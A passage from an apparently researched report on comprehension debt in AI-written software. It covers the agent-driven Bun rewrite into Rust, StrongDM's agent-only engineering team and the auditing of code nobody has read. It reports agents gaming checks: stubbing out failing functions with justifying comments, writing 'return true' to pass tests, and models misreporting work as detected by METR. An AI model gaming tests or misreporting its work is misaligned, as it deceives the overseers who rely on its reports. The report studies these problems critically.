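Telemetry can show that reviewers have more to read, but finding out whether they stopped reading requires their own accounts. The fullest record from beginners is *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (Ahmad, 2026), which analyses 621 diary entries by 207 students at Karlstad University in Sweden. The students worked in small teams for eight weeks on an app with features such as mood tracking and step counting. They could use any AI tool, and the diaries did not count towards their grades.

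Some students pasted in a whole file, described the change they wanted and used whatever came back. This usually caused no trouble until they had to change the same code later in the project. One student then struggled to understand even the simplest syntax. Ahmad also describes a vicious circle in which students turned to AI because they lacked knowledge of a subject, and for the same reason didn't notice when its answers were wrong. Relying on AI gave them less of the practice that might have taught them to notice.

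Experienced developers also accept code they haven't understood, and some do so knowingly. For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), Lyu, Williams and colleagues interviewed 20 people at 12 organisations who build AI agents for software work, most of them at large technology companies, and then surveyed 80 others. One interviewee had not written a line of code in six months but had probably submitted more than 100,000. Another knew there was "a landmine in the AI-generated code" but felt unable to stop and deal with it. Lyu and colleagues use the term "comprehension debt" only when developers deliberately put off understanding the code. That seems too narrow, since a bank that never noticed it didn't understand its code will have just as much trouble changing its fees.

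Reviewers often fail to catch up. One interviewee said that a week's commits had grown from a few hundred lines to 10,000 or 20,000, and that people had started to give up. Reading 20,000 lines at 50 a minute, without stopping to think, would take almost seven hours. At another organisation, AI-written code was on course to grow from about four million lines a year to fifteen million a month. The practitioner articles reviewed by Tavantzis and colleagues also report that AI-written code looks polished, which tempts reviewers to relax. Reviewers can ordinarily assume that the author understands the code, but with AI that may be false.

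MIT Sloan Management Review found a related problem in interviews with staff from junior developers to chief information officers, in industries including insurance, defence and financial technology. A developer at a large company said that a junior engineer with AI can write code as fast as a senior one without knowing what problems it will cause. Other interviewees complained in 2025 that AI could not see the rest of a company's code, but agents can now search a whole repository. In Lyu and colleagues' more recent interviews, participants complained that AI lacks knowledge that nobody wrote down. One participant explained that a developer can ask a colleague why the code is the way it is, but "the model has no way to ask".

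When unread code breaks, some teams give the problem back to the AI. One of Lyu and colleagues' interviewees said that nobody can understand the code, so the team gives the bug to an agent, which analyses and fixes it, and the team then reruns its tests. The owners of COBOL programs did not have this option in the 1990s. It may work well for a long time, but the team learns little from the repair and depends more on the agent for the next one. The team also depends on a model that can change without warning. Interviewees reported that a supplier's update to the model could make a whole system better or worse when the team had changed nothing. Among survey respondents, who build AI tools for a living, only 53.9% rated handing maintenance back to AI as effective.

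### What teams do to keep up

The simplest remedy is to produce less code at a time. One developer quoted by Tavantzis and colleagues never generates more code than they can review in one sitting. Other developers use AI freely for prototypes and repetitive work but keep people closely involved in payments, logins and the deletion of data. MIT Sloan Management Review advises companies to consider avoiding AI-written code altogether where inexperienced developers are working on old systems, which would describe many institutions that still run COBOL.

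Many practitioners also recommend a comprehension gate, a rule that nobody may merge code they cannot explain. In one version, the agent quizzes the developer about the code and blocks the commit until they can answer. Similarly, one of Ahmad's students, without being told to, rewrote AI-generated code and made sure they understood it before using it. A gate would probably have caught the late-fee exemption, because the developer would have had to explain a rule they had never asked for.

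Limits and gates both slow a team to roughly the speed at which its members can understand code, so the team loses part of the savings expected from the agent. A manager with a deadline therefore has a reason to relax them. They may work best if the merge software strictly enforces them, with separate settings for the most important code. Asking for more careful review is less promising, because reviewers at the company that He and colleagues studied already have twice as much to read.

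Recording the reasons for a change takes much less effort. Practitioners suggest a short note on what problem the change solves, why the team chose this approach and which assumptions it depends on. When Avelino and colleagues asked developers in 2015 how a project could survive the loss of its main authors, documentation was by far the most common answer. Naur's compiler story shows that documents may not pass on a whole design, but they can preserve the reason for a rule. Of Lyu and colleagues' respondents, 83.8% rated writing recurring project knowledge into reusable instructions for agents as effective, and almost as many favoured having agents stop and ask a person when knowledge is missing.

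Teams spread understanding beyond one person by rotating reviewers and code ownership, working in pairs, or holding regular walkthroughs of AI-written code. MIT Sloan Management Review recommends that senior developers use reviews to coach junior colleagues in judging AI output. This coaching could help prevent a shortage of people who can read the code, as happened with COBOL, but it takes time from the senior developers who have the most to review.

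None of these studies tested whether the remedies work. The survey percentages show what people think of a practice, and the practitioner articles mostly describe what worked for the people who wrote them. The laboratory experiments give some support for staying involved in the code, but even in those, participants chose for themselves whether to review carefully.

### How common is the problem?

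These accounts show that developers merge code they don't understand and explain how it happens, but they can't establish how often. Ahmad describes patterns without counting how many students followed each one, and the students chose what to write about. Lyu and colleagues found their interviewees largely through personal contacts, conferences and referrals, and people who build coding agents probably use them more than most programmers do. MIT Sloan Management Review doesn't give the number of its interviews.

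The 76 sources in the review by Tavantzis and colleagues are even less suitable for counting cases, and the researchers deliberately reported no frequencies. They searched for phrases such as "cognitive debt" and "loss of understanding", so they would find few teams that used agents without such trouble. The sources are not independent, because many of the articles were responses to Storey. Publication peaked in March 2026, the month after her post made the term "cognitive debt" popular. The search could also miss teams that had lost their understanding without noticing, because they would not have written about it.

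To estimate a rate, researchers would have to pick merged changes at random and ask the people who submitted and approved them to explain what the code does and why. A bank could do this for its own programs. One practitioner in the review proposes a quarterly audit. A team would list the files that change most often, mark those that AI wrote and check whether two engineers can explain each one. Another source warns against scoring individuals, and Tavantzis and colleagues agree, because developers who expect their managers to judge them on the results may hide what they don't know.

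## Two systems written and maintained by AI

Bun is a tool that runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser, and it gets more than 22 million downloads a month. In May 2026, AI agents translated most of it into the programming language Rust in 11 days. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, described the work two months later in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026). Anthropic has owned Bun since December 2025 and makes Claude, the model behind the agents, so the main account comes from an employee of the company that sells the model. Anthropic also had a reason to be careful, because its coding agent, Claude Code, runs on Bun.

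Sumner wanted to leave the old language, Zig, because Bun had too many memory bugs. A program borrows memory and has to give each piece back exactly once. If it doesn't, it uses more and more memory. If it gives a piece back twice, or keeps using it after giving it back, it may crash. Zig programmers write this clean-up by hand. The new language, Rust, does much of it automatically, and its compiler rejects many programs that would misuse memory. Sumner says the team would never have translated the code by hand. He estimated that this would take three engineers who knew the code about a year, during which they could not fix or add anything else.

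### How the agents translated Bun

Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each common pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust, and Claude wrote up the conclusions as a porting guide. Agents then went through the code to work out how long each stored piece of data had to stay in memory, which Rust, unlike Zig, often requires programmers to state. The plan was to keep the old program's structure, so that the Rust would read like a line-by-line translation, and tidy it up later.

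Sumner tried the method on three of the 1,448 Zig files. For each file, one agent translated the code, two reviewed the translation, and a fourth applied the corrections. He kept the reviewers separate from the translator so that they did not see its reasoning, and told them to find ways the code was wrong. In one later case, the reviewers caught code that compiled and looked plausible but freed memory that another component would still use and then free again.

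When Sumner set the agents to work on all the files, they began interfering with each other's unsaved changes within two minutes. He banned the commands that caused this and divided the work among four copies of the code, with 16 agents on each. At their fastest, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, but none of the code worked yet.

The compiler then reported about 16,000 errors, which the agents divided up and fixed, again with two reviewers for every fix. Some agents got rid of errors by replacing the faulty functions with empty ones, and wrote long comments to justify these workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and says the problem stopped within a few hours.

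Finally, the agents had to make the new program pass Bun's existing test suite. The tests are in TypeScript, a close relative of JavaScript, so they work the same way whichever language Bun itself is written in. On one version of Linux, the suite makes nearly 1.4 million checks. After the first full run on the team's test servers, the agents cut the number of failing test files from 972 to 23 in two days. On 14 May every test passed on all six types of machine. Sumner checked that the tests were really running, tried some commands himself and merged the code. By his account, nobody had skipped or deleted a test.

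At Anthropic's public prices, the agents' work before the merge would have cost about $165,000, not counting Sumner's own time. The first stable release came on 20 August, more than three months later, so the "11 days" covers only the time it took to get code that passed the tests.

### Could anybody have read it?

The merge added 1,009,272 lines. People read code at very different speeds, but suppose a careful reviewer gets through 300 lines an hour:

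1,009,272 ÷ 300 ≈ 3,360 hours

Eleven days contain 264 hours, so finishing in that time would have taken 13 people reading day and night, or about 38 people reading eight hours a day. Even at 50 lines a minute, which is closer to skimming, one person would have needed 336 hours. A reviewer would also have had to compare the Rust with the Zig while the agents were rewriting much of the code. Sumner later put Bun's Rust code at about 780,000 lines, which would reduce the careful reading to 2,600 hours but would not change the conclusion.

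Sumner read a lot of the Rust next to the Zig, but doesn't claim to have read it all. He also checked that the reviewing agents were catching real discrepancies and following the guide. When he found a problem, he usually changed the agents' instructions and had them redo the work.

After the merge the team had more time, with 14 weeks until the stable release. Six people reading 40 hours a week could just about have read every line if the code had stayed the same, but it kept changing. In August the developer Tero Piirainen, a Bun user since 2022, looked up who had recently been changing it. According to his article *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, Bun's own bot account had made about 15,800 commits in a month and Sumner 790. More than 5,000 proposed changes were waiting for a decision. Piirainen also quotes Sumner as saying that six months earlier most proposed changes had come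 from people prompting Claude, whereas now most "come from Claude prompting Claude". For this reason, some commentators have discussed Bun as a small example of gradual disempowerment.

Counting unread lines overestimates the comprehension debt that the translation itself created. Sumner argues that anyone who understood the Zig code can understand the Rust because the agents kept its structure, and the functions he prints side by side look very similar. In Naur's terms, the people who had the theory of Bun were still there in May and had mainly lost their familiarity with the code's wording. But that theory goes out of date as agents change the program, as Lehman would have expected. The bot's 15,800 commits a month probably threaten the team's understanding more than the million translated lines do.

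### A failure that passed the tests

By July the team knew of 19 regressions, things that had worked in the Zig version but broke in the Rust one, and had fixed them all. Sumner explains several in detail, including one in which an agent left a temporary number in the code.

Bun keeps long file names in a list and puts any overflow into extra blocks. In the Zig version, each block held 2,048 names. The agent that translated this part set the block size to 64 instead of carrying over the calculation, and left a comment that a later phase would supply the proper value. Nobody replaced the number before the merge. This cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. When some projects exceeded that limit, they also hit a counting error that the agents had copied from the Zig code, and Bun crashed.

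Two reviewing agents should have checked this code. They either missed the 64 or accepted it as temporary, and the test suite evidently had no project large enough to reveal the mistake. The crash was still an improvement in one way, because on Macs and Linux the old version would have written past the end of the list without warning. The crash was also easier to explain than a pivot year in an old COBOL program, because the agent had written its reason next to the 64.

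A human reviewer might have missed some of the other regressions too. One piece of Zig code did necessary work inside a check that always runs. The Rust version looked almost identical, but Rust leaves that kind of check out of the copy that users receive, so the work inside it was left out too. As a result, a feature that refreshes a web page while a developer edits it failed for users, although it worked in the copy that Bun's own developers tested. To catch the mistake, a reviewer would have needed to know this difference between the languages.

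These failures are well documented because Bun's code is public and Sumner chose to write about them. The Rust version was still a preview when he wrote, though Claude Code was already using it, and he does not say how many people the failures affected. The failures also arose in translating existing software, so the new version could be checked against the old one. If a bank's agent misunderstood a new fee rule, the bank would have no earlier version of that rule's code to check against.

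### How the Rust version has done in use

Claude Code switched to the Rust version on 17 June. Sumner says it started 10% faster on Linux and that otherwise "barely anyone noticed". In July, Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files in the copy of Claude Code on his computer, which convinced him that the new version was running on users' machines.

The stable release, Bun 1.4, came six weeks after the date Sumner had first announced, and Piirainen complains about a string of broken promises in between. The release notes (Bun, 2026) report fixes for more than 2,900 issues and up to 35% less memory use. Those figures don't measure the effect of the translation, because they cover everything since version 1.3.0, including a change to the way Bun allocates memory. Sumner had earlier given a more useful figure. By July, the Rust version had fixed 128 bugs that still occurred in the last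 Zig version. In one of his tests, which built the same small project 2,000 times in a row, the last Zig version ended up using 6,745 megabytes of memory and the Rust version 609.

Trigger.dev, an outside user of Bun that runs tasks for software developers, also found improvements when it compared its old Bun setup with one based on version 1.4.4. Allam (2026), in *The Bun runtime, now even bunnier*, reports that with the new setup each container (the isolated package in which a task runs) used 41% less memory and started 18% faster. But the old setup also ran Trigger.dev's own code on Node.js, a rival to Bun, so some of the improvement may have come from removing Node.js.

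Allam also warned customers about an unresolved regression in Bun 1.4 that affects some software for connecting to Google's cloud services, and told those who depend on that software to stay on the old version for now. He does not say whether the translation caused the regression. In October, Bun was also affected by a serious security flaw in Brotli, a component for decompressing data. The Hacker News' *Brotli Decoder Flaw Behind Node.js RCE Also Affects Bun, Python and Other* (2026) reports that the flaw also affected Node.js and Python packages, so it is little evidence about the translation.

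The agents' work has therefore held up reasonably well for half a year, including on a great many developers' machines. None of these users describes a major failure. The team has also kept releasing new versions. *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026), released in October, lists 166 more fixes along with new features, so agents have not yet made the program too tangled to change. But Bun still has its creator, and COBOL programs ran for decades before their owners faced the hardest changes.

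### What the critics dispute

Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, criticized the reasoning behind the merge in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026). He points out that Sumner relied on the test suite to catch errors in a million lines that no person had reviewed, even though the same suite had missed the bugs that made Sumner give up on Zig. Kelley thinks the Bun team could have removed those bugs by putting in the engineering time. He is not neutral, since relations between the two projects had broken down and he writes that he was glad to see Bun leave.

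His argument about the tests is still good, since all 19 regressions got past the suite. But tests of a translation only have to show that the new program does what the old one did, and the suite was much better suited to that than to finding hidden memory bugs. Sumner was counting on Rust's compiler to prevent those bugs, so the dispute depends partly on how much of Bun the compiler protects.

Rust programmers can mark a block of code as "unsafe", which allows operations that the compiler cannot check. Bun needs such blocks to work with its C and C++ components. In July the code contained about 13,000 uses of the "unsafe" keyword, covering some 27,000 of its 780,000 lines, and 78% of the blocks were one line long. Piirainen takes the number of blocks as a sign that the project did not deliver the memory safety it promised. But Zig has no such keyword, so the Bun team at least has a better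 idea than before of where to look for memory errors.

The keyword is useful only if the agents marked every dangerous function, and they had missed at least one. Two days after the merge, *Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) summarised a report of undefined behaviour in code that was supposedly safe. Undefined behaviour means that the rules of the language no longer determine what the program does, so it may work normally, crash or corrupt data. A function for handling file paths let other code refer to memory that the program might already have released. The proposed fix was to mark the function as unsafe, which warns other programmers to take care when using it but does not remove the danger.

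The Bun team now runs part of its code through Miri, a tool that looks for undefined behaviour while a program runs. This should catch more such mistakes, but according to Rust's documentation, Miri can find undefined behaviour only in the runs it examines and cannot establish that the code is sound in general.

The critics also disagree with Sumner about the alternative of improving the Zig code. Piirainen suggests that the team could have used the same AI effort to produce disciplined Zig that people understood. *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026) accepts that aggressively restructuring the Zig code might have worked too, but says nobody knows which approach would have been cheaper. The Bun team could have settled this with an experiment, since the agents needed less than two weeks for the Rust rewrite, but it did not run one.

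Simon Willison defends the project in a commentary also titled *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026). He argues that the tests were crucial because they did not depend on the language Bun was written in, so agents could use them to check a completely new version. He later quoted Paul Dix, who rejects the objection that the job was easy because the agents had an old program to compare with. Dix was impressed that AI wrote a million lines and then refined them over the following months into reliable software.

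Few institutions could copy the method as it stands. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, it requires a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely robust test suite, and a willingness to spend a lot of money without knowing how well the project will go. A bank can find the money, but the engineer who knew its COBOL programs has often retired. If the tests are also poor, agents can translate the code quickly and nobody will be able to tell whether the translation is correct.

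### StrongDM and its hidden scenarios

Sumner read some of the code that agents wrote for Bun. At StrongDM, which sells software for controlling who may log in to which systems, the charter of a three-engineer team bars people from writing or reviewing code. According to Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?*, the team started in July 2025 and published its method on 6 February 2026.

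The engineers write specifications and leave the programming to agents. At first the agents exploited the tests by writing code that consisted of "return true", which always gives the answer yes. In a login system, such a function would pass every test where the right answer was yes, but it would let everybody in.

StrongDM responded by writing scenarios, which are step-by-step descriptions of how a real customer would use the product. The engineers hide these scenarios from the agents that write the code, so the agents cannot tailor the code to the scenarios. Another AI system then judges how often the software would have done what the customer needed, which produces a satisfaction score instead of a list of passes and failures.

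StrongDM's products have to work with other companies' services, such as Okta, which manages logins, and Slack, a messaging service. Testing against the real services would be slow and expensive, and might break something, so the team had agents build working imitations of six of them, including their unusual behaviour. The team runs thousands of scenarios an hour against these imitations. Programmers could always have written them, but nobody would have paid for that just for testing.

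The hidden scenarios are a sensible answer to the "return true" problem, but Stanford Law School raises the deeper objection that if similar models write the code and judge it, both may overlook the same thing. A person testing a colleague's program finds mistakes because the two usually make different assumptions. The imitations add to this risk. If an agent misunderstands how Okta handles expired passwords, it may build that error into both the product and the imitation, and every scenario will pass.

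Under StrongDM's rules, nobody would read the line in the late-fee program that exempts new accounts, so testing would reveal the exemption only if a scenario included a new customer who pays late. Even then, a judge that evaluates whether the customer got what they needed might give the program a high score, because the customer paid no fee. The scenario would also have to state what the bank wants.

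There is very little evidence on how well the method works. Stanford Law School's account dates from two days after StrongDM's announcement and mostly covers who would be legally responsible for code that nobody has reviewed. It mentions working demonstrations by October 2025 but gives no failure rates, security test results or customer reports, and StrongDM appears to have published none since. The case shows that a security company is willing to work this way, but it is too early to say whether other companies should.

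### If agents can rewrite code, does anybody need to understand it?

On the day of Bun's merge, the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto said that Bun could now probably be rewritten in any language its owners wanted within a week or two. If programs are that easy to replace, an institution could regenerate them from a specification whenever it wanted a change, as Haldar imagined. Comprehension debt would then hardly matter, because the institution would throw away the code it didn't understand.

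Oren Eini, who reviews changes to a 15-year-old program with over a million lines, rejects this idea in *Maintainability in the age of coding agents*. One of his reasons is Hyrum's law, the observation that once a program has enough users, somebody will depend on each of its observable behaviors, whether or not its makers promised it. People may rely on how fast the program runs or the order in which it lists its results. A specification rarely mentions such things, so a regenerated program may change them.

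Something like this happened with Bun. The Zig version ignored a stray byte at the end of a certain kind of text. The first Rust version crashed on it, and the team had to go back to ignoring the byte. Users also had to adapt to changes that were not translation errors. エンジニアノート's *Bun 1.3→1.4 移行ログ* (2026) describes four things that broke when a Japanese developer upgraded to version 1.4. One was that Bun now rejected loosely written settings files it used to accept. Small edits fixed all four, but the developer had depended on the old behaviour without knowing it.

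Eini also values the work that went into old code and the months of real use that tested it. If a developer spends a week with an agent getting one feature exactly right, and a model rewrites it from scratch six months later, the results of that week are lost. The new version also hasn't been tested by months of use, so somebody has to check it all over again.

Eini is less convincing on AI review. He calls having one agent write code and another review it "a short trip to madness", yet Bun's reviewing agents caught real and subtle mistakes. They had an advantage because the Zig program defined the correct behaviour. Eini's underlying point is that somebody still has to say exactly what a system should do, and he jokes that programmers already do this by coding.

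Bun therefore supports a limited version of the regeneration argument. Agents can replace code that nobody has fully read if there is a good enough standard outside that code to check the replacement against. For the translation, the standard was the old program and its test suite. For new work, the team can use tests that other people wrote. It runs part of the Node.js test suite on every change, and when it added a tool for checking TypeScript programs in October, it could measure the tool against TypeScript's own conformance tests.

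A bank has one of these standards, the output of its old COBOL fee program, but it has no conformance suite for its fees. It could run the old program and an agent's replacement on the same ten years of payments and compare the results to the penny. That would be an excellent test of a translation, and the new program would still exempt accounts less than 32 days old. But once the bank wants to change its fees, the old results are not always right, and somebody has to know what the exemption was for to decide which differences to accept.

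If the bank regenerates the program from its own tests instead, any rule the tests don't cover may change without anyone at the bank noticing. Customers who lose money from the change will probably complain, but those who gain have little reason to.

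## Whether code that nobody understands can be audited

An audit lets someone other than the maker establish what a system does and whether it does what it should. Auditors don't have to understand every line of code, just as the accountants who audit a bank don't have to know how its card readers work. They need an understandable statement of what the program should do and a way to compare the program with it. They can make this comparison even for code that no person has read. For many old programs, though, no such statement exists outside the code.

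### What an auditor has to establish

Suppose a state pays unemployment benefits with a program that coding agents translated from COBOL into Java. Nobody at the benefits agency has read the Java closely. An auditor would have to answer four questions about it:

- What does the program do? The auditor should be able to work out what it will pay any claimant.
- Does that match the law? This takes someone who can interpret the statute as well as someone who can examine the program.
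- Why did a particular decision come out as it did? If a claimant appeals against a payment from last March, the agency needs the version of the program that ran in March, the data it used and the rule it applied.
- Who answers for the result? Some official has to be able to defend the payment or correct it.

The agency may know to the penny what its program pays without knowing whether the payments are lawful. It may also have a perfect record of how the program reached a decision under a rule that no official ever approved.

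An auditor can read the code, run it on chosen cases, have an AI system read it, or have a computer check a proof about it. These methods differ in which mistakes they can find, even very simple ones.

### A benefit that is a dollar short

Suppose the statute sets the weekly benefit at 60% of the claimant's average weekly wage, rounded to the nearest dollar, with 50 cents rounding up. The program calculates the 60% correctly and then drops the cents.

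| Average weekly wage | 60% of the wage | Benefit under the statute | Benefit the program pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| $610 | $366.00 | $366 | $366 |
| $611 | $366.60 | $367 | $366 |
| $612 | $367.20 | $367 | $367 |
| $613 | $367.80 | $368 | $367 |
| $614 | $368.40 | $368 | $368 |

The pattern repeats every five dollars, so if the agency records wages in whole dollars and those wages are spread evenly, the program underpays two claimants in five by a dollar a week. Among 100,000 people who draw benefits for 26 weeks, 40,000 lose $26 each, a total of $1.04 million. Few of them would notice, and the program never overpays anyone, so nobody at the agency has a reason to look into it.

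A COBOL programmer could easily make this mistake. When a result has more decimal places than its field can hold, COBOL drops the extra digits unless the programmer has added the word ROUNDED. Somebody forgot that word decades ago, and the agents, told to preserve the program's behaviour, reproduced the truncation in Java.

### Reading the code

A person who compares the right line with the statute can find this error in a minute. Unlike a test run, the line also shows what happens to every claimant, not just the ones somebody thought to try. But the line doesn't look wrong by itself, because rounding down is sometimes correct. The US Social Security system, for example, deliberately rounds monthly payments down to a whole dollar. A reader who knows Java but not this statute would probably miss the error.

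The harder problem is reading enough of the code to reach a given line. One careful reader, working full time at 300 lines an hour, would need about 16 years to read the code of Wisconsin's unemployment system, and programmers would keep changing it throughout.

Auditors can avoid most of this reading by finding the line that issues the payment and tracing the amount back to the wage, as programmers traced dates during the year 2000 repairs. This works well if the program calculates the benefit in one place. But an old program may calculate it separately for new claims, appeals and the recovery of overpayments, and an auditor who finds one of these calculations may not know that the others exist.

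People miss errors even when they read the right lines. Participants in a study by Oertel and colleagues overlooked about a third of the errors in short programs they had never seen. An outside auditor works with a far longer program and a description of it that may be out of date.

If the program has changed since last March, an auditor can't explain a payment made then by reading the current code. The auditor can explain it only if the agency kept the old version and the claimant's data.

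### What a passing test suite shows

How much a passing test suite tells an auditor depends on who chose the inputs and where the expected answers came from.

Suppose a clerk tests the benefit program with wages of $500, $550, $600 and so on. Every test passes, because 60% of any multiple of five dollars is a whole number of dollars and there are no cents to drop. A thousand tests of this kind would reveal no more about the rounding than one. If the clerk instead picks whole-dollar wages at random, each test has a 40% chance of exposing the error. The chance that ten of them all miss it is

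0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.006

or about 0.6%. An experienced tester wouldn't rely on luck, and would go straight to the point at which the rule changes. A wage of $612.49 should give $367 and a wage of $612.50 should give $368. The program pays $367 for both.

All this assumes that the clerk works out the expected answers from the statute. In a migration, the agency would more likely get them by running the old COBOL program. The old program also drops the cents, so the new one would pass every test even though neither follows the law.

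Tests are also bad at catching errors in rare cases. If the error affects only claimants with an unusual work history, one in every 100,000, a random sample of 10,000 claims has only about a 10% chance of including one of them. If 3,000 randomly chosen claims all turn out to be correct, auditors can be about 95% confident that the program gets fewer than one claim in a thousand wrong. For an agency with 100,000 claimants, that still allows for up to 100 wrong payments, and the people affected may all have the same unusual circumstances.

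Not every program is easy to test. In April, Cognition (2026), which sells the coding agent Devin, distinguished between batch jobs and live transaction systems. It estimated that batch jobs, such as overnight settlements, make up 30% to 50% of COBOL migrations. An agent can rerun such a job on its own machine until the new output matches the old. In a live system, the rules are tangled up with a database that has changed over decades, and there are no clean pairs of inputs and outputs to test against. Although a vendor has little reason to understate what its product can do, the company considered agents unable to migrate these systems autonomously at the time.

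Some old programs have no tests either. *Modernizing complex legacy code with AI agents* (2026), by the French AI company Mistral, describes moving 40,000 lines of Fortran, another old language, into C++ for a European energy operator. The program, which simulated the physics of underground reservoirs, had no test suite or central documentation. An auditor of such a program first has to find or create something to test it against.

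### AI as the reader

An AI system doesn't get tired, so it could in principle read programs that are too long for human auditors. The best evidence on how well models follow COBOL comes from tests in which they translate it.

OpenAI's *Advancing coding in low‑resource programming languages*, published in October 2026, describes two tests. In MultiLangBench, a model has to build a SQLite-compatible database engine from scratch in each of 20 programming languages. In the other test, a model has to translate COBOL applications into a different language without changing what they do. Miranda (2026), in *ChatGPT ya programa en COBOL*, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 10.9% of the time on the COBOL part of MultiLangBench, and the newer GPT-6 Astra 72.1%. Astra's COBOL score was still below its average of 87.4% across all the languages.

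OpenAI used GPT-6.1 Sol to migrate the programs to C++, Java, Kotlin, Python and Rust. A migration counted as a success only if the new program's output matched the original's byte for byte in every hidden test. The model succeeded 86.6% of the time at low reasoning effort and 97.9% at high effort, so it failed about one time in seven and one time in 48, respectively. Those rates may be good enough for a single overnight job if the tests reveal which attempts failed.

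#### An outside test with a strange result

Models do less well in *Code Migration* (2026) by Vals AI, which tests models independently. By the end of October, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the highest score, passing 69.83% of the hidden tests, and GPT-6.1 Sol had passed 65.12%. Most of the test doesn't involve COBOL. It consists of 30 open-source programs in modern languages, each of which the model has to translate into four other languages. Claude Fable 5 completely reproduced six of these 120 migrations, and no other model completely reproduced any.

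The remaining ten projects go from COBOL to Java. The 30 modern programs have three times the weight of the COBOL projects in the overall score, so anyone can work out the COBOL score from the published figures. GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 63.5% on the modern languages, which gives

COBOL score = 4 × 65.12 − 3 × 63.5 ≈ 70%

The same calculation gives about 70% for more than twenty other models, including several that did less than half as well as GPT-6.1 Sol on the modern languages, and no model scored higher. Models of such different ability are unlikely to get the same score by chance. The most likely explanation is that they all completely passed the same seven of the ten COBOL projects and got nothing for the other three. Those three may contain something that no current model can handle, or their tests may be faulty. Vals AI has since replaced this version of the benchmark with one that uses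 revised tests.

If this explanation is right, the two sets of results are closer than they look, because leading models can translate most small COBOL systems exactly. But an agency with a failing migration couldn't tell from a failed test alone whether the program or the test was wrong, and the same problem makes these scores hard to interpret.

Both companies measured whether a model can preserve what a program does. If a model noticed the missing ROUNDED and added it, the new program would pay $368 for a wage of $613 instead of the original's $367, and the whole migration would fail under OpenAI's rules. That is sensible for a migration, since an agent should not change benefits on its own initiative. But it means even a perfect score is evidence only about the auditor's first question, what the program does.

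#### From translation to explanation

Auditors need an account of the rules more than a Java version of them. Kalohia (2026), in *Leveraging Generative AI for Extracting Business Requirements*, used AI to extract requirements from 3.4 million lines of legacy code in COBOL and PL/I, another old business language. Analysis was about 3.2 times faster, and the results were more consistent and easier to trace. Auditors also need the requirements to be correct, which faster analysis does not ensure.

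Kalmantic measured the accuracy of five models, now old, on LegacyCodeBench, a set of 200 real COBOL programs. They scored between 89% and 91% on "behavioral fidelity". The general-purpose models did about as well as those designed for COBOL, and the hardest programs lowered the scores by no more than nine percentage points. Newer models probably do better, but an explanation that is right about nine-tenths of a benefit program could easily be wrong about the rounding.

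An auditor can guard against this by asking for faults rather than reassurance. Suppose the auditor gives a model the statute and the code and asks where they differ. A good model should find the rounding error and can support the finding with an example, such as a wage of $613, for which the statute gives $368 and the program pays $367. The auditor can check the example with a calculator and one run of the program, without having to trust the model. Similarly, if a model doing a security audit reports a way to break into a system, the maintainers can try it on a test machine.

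If the model reports that the statute and the code agree, the auditor has no specific discrepancy to check. The report might be right, or the model might have missed a line that a tired person would also miss. AI readers are therefore much better at showing that a program is faulty than at showing that it is sound, but an institution that pays for an audit usually wants to hear that the program is sound.

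#### Does the explanation restore understanding?

A model's explanation of a program helps an audit if the auditor uses it to learn how the program works. After reading that the program drops the cents, the auditor should be able to predict, before running it, that a wage of $616 will produce a payment of $369, because 60% of $616 is $369.60. If several such predictions come out right, the auditor knows something about the program that no longer depends on the model. If the auditor only files the explanation, nobody understands either the explanation or the program.

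Volume is still a problem here, though a smaller one. The requirements extracted from 3.4 million lines of code make a long document, and someone who knows the law has to read it. That is far less work than reading the code, and a lawyer can do it without learning COBOL.

Checking code still requires experienced people. The management scholars Edward Anderson, Geoffrey Parker and Burcu Tan interviewed dozens of programmers for their study of generative AI in MIT Sloan Management Review. Texas McCombs' *AI Is Quick but Risky for Updating Old Software* reports that Anderson, a professor at the University of Texas, worries most about AI-written patches to old systems that are already full of shortcuts and quick fixes. He expects models to add more technical debt per line than a well-trained engineer would, because they learn from existing code, including its defects. He wants companies to keep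 someone with enough training and experience "to catch the AI when it's making mistakes", and notes that such people are retiring.

Anderson also advises teams to document when and why they use AI, so that they can develop better guidelines. These records would help auditors too. An auditor who read that an agent had instructions to reproduce the old program exactly would know why the new Java drops the cents.

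His claim about technical debt is based on interviews and a general argument about training data, and the programmers' experience predates the current models. Liu and colleagues' figures on code smells are slight evidence against the claim. His advice about experienced checkers doesn't depend on whether the claim is right.

#### When author and auditor are similar models

Suppose the model that wrote a program and the model that audits it each miss one error in ten. If they miss errors independently, only one error in a hundred gets past both. If they miss the same errors, one in ten still gets through. Real pairs are presumably somewhere in between. The Vals AI results are weak evidence that models from different companies can fail on the same tasks, but faulty tests would produce the same pattern.

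Two models could make the same rounding mistake. Suppose the agency asks one model to correct the program and another to calculate the right payments independently. A wage of $607.50 gives exactly $364.50, which the statute requires rounding up to $365. Many financial programs, and Python's standard rounding function, instead round exact halves to the nearest even number, which gives $364. If both models have learned this convention and apply it instead of the statute's rule, both will arrive at $364, and the agency could mistake their agreement for confirmation that the figure is correct.

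An auditor can reduce this risk by using models from different companies and giving them different material. A model that sees only the statute can't copy an error from the code. The auditor can also work out a few dozen payments by hand, choosing awkward ones such as exact halves.

Models also sometimes misreport their work or exploit a weakness in a test instead of doing the task. METR (2026) detected such cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. Vals AI runs a separate check on every migration and gives no marks to a program that merely wraps the original or contains the expected outputs.

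### Checking a proof that nobody follows

Formal verification is a computer-checked proof that a program meets a specification, written in logic, for every input covered. The proof may have many thousands of steps, but each must follow from earlier ones by one of a fixed set of logical rules. A computer can check the steps one at a time, which doesn't require understanding why the proof works.

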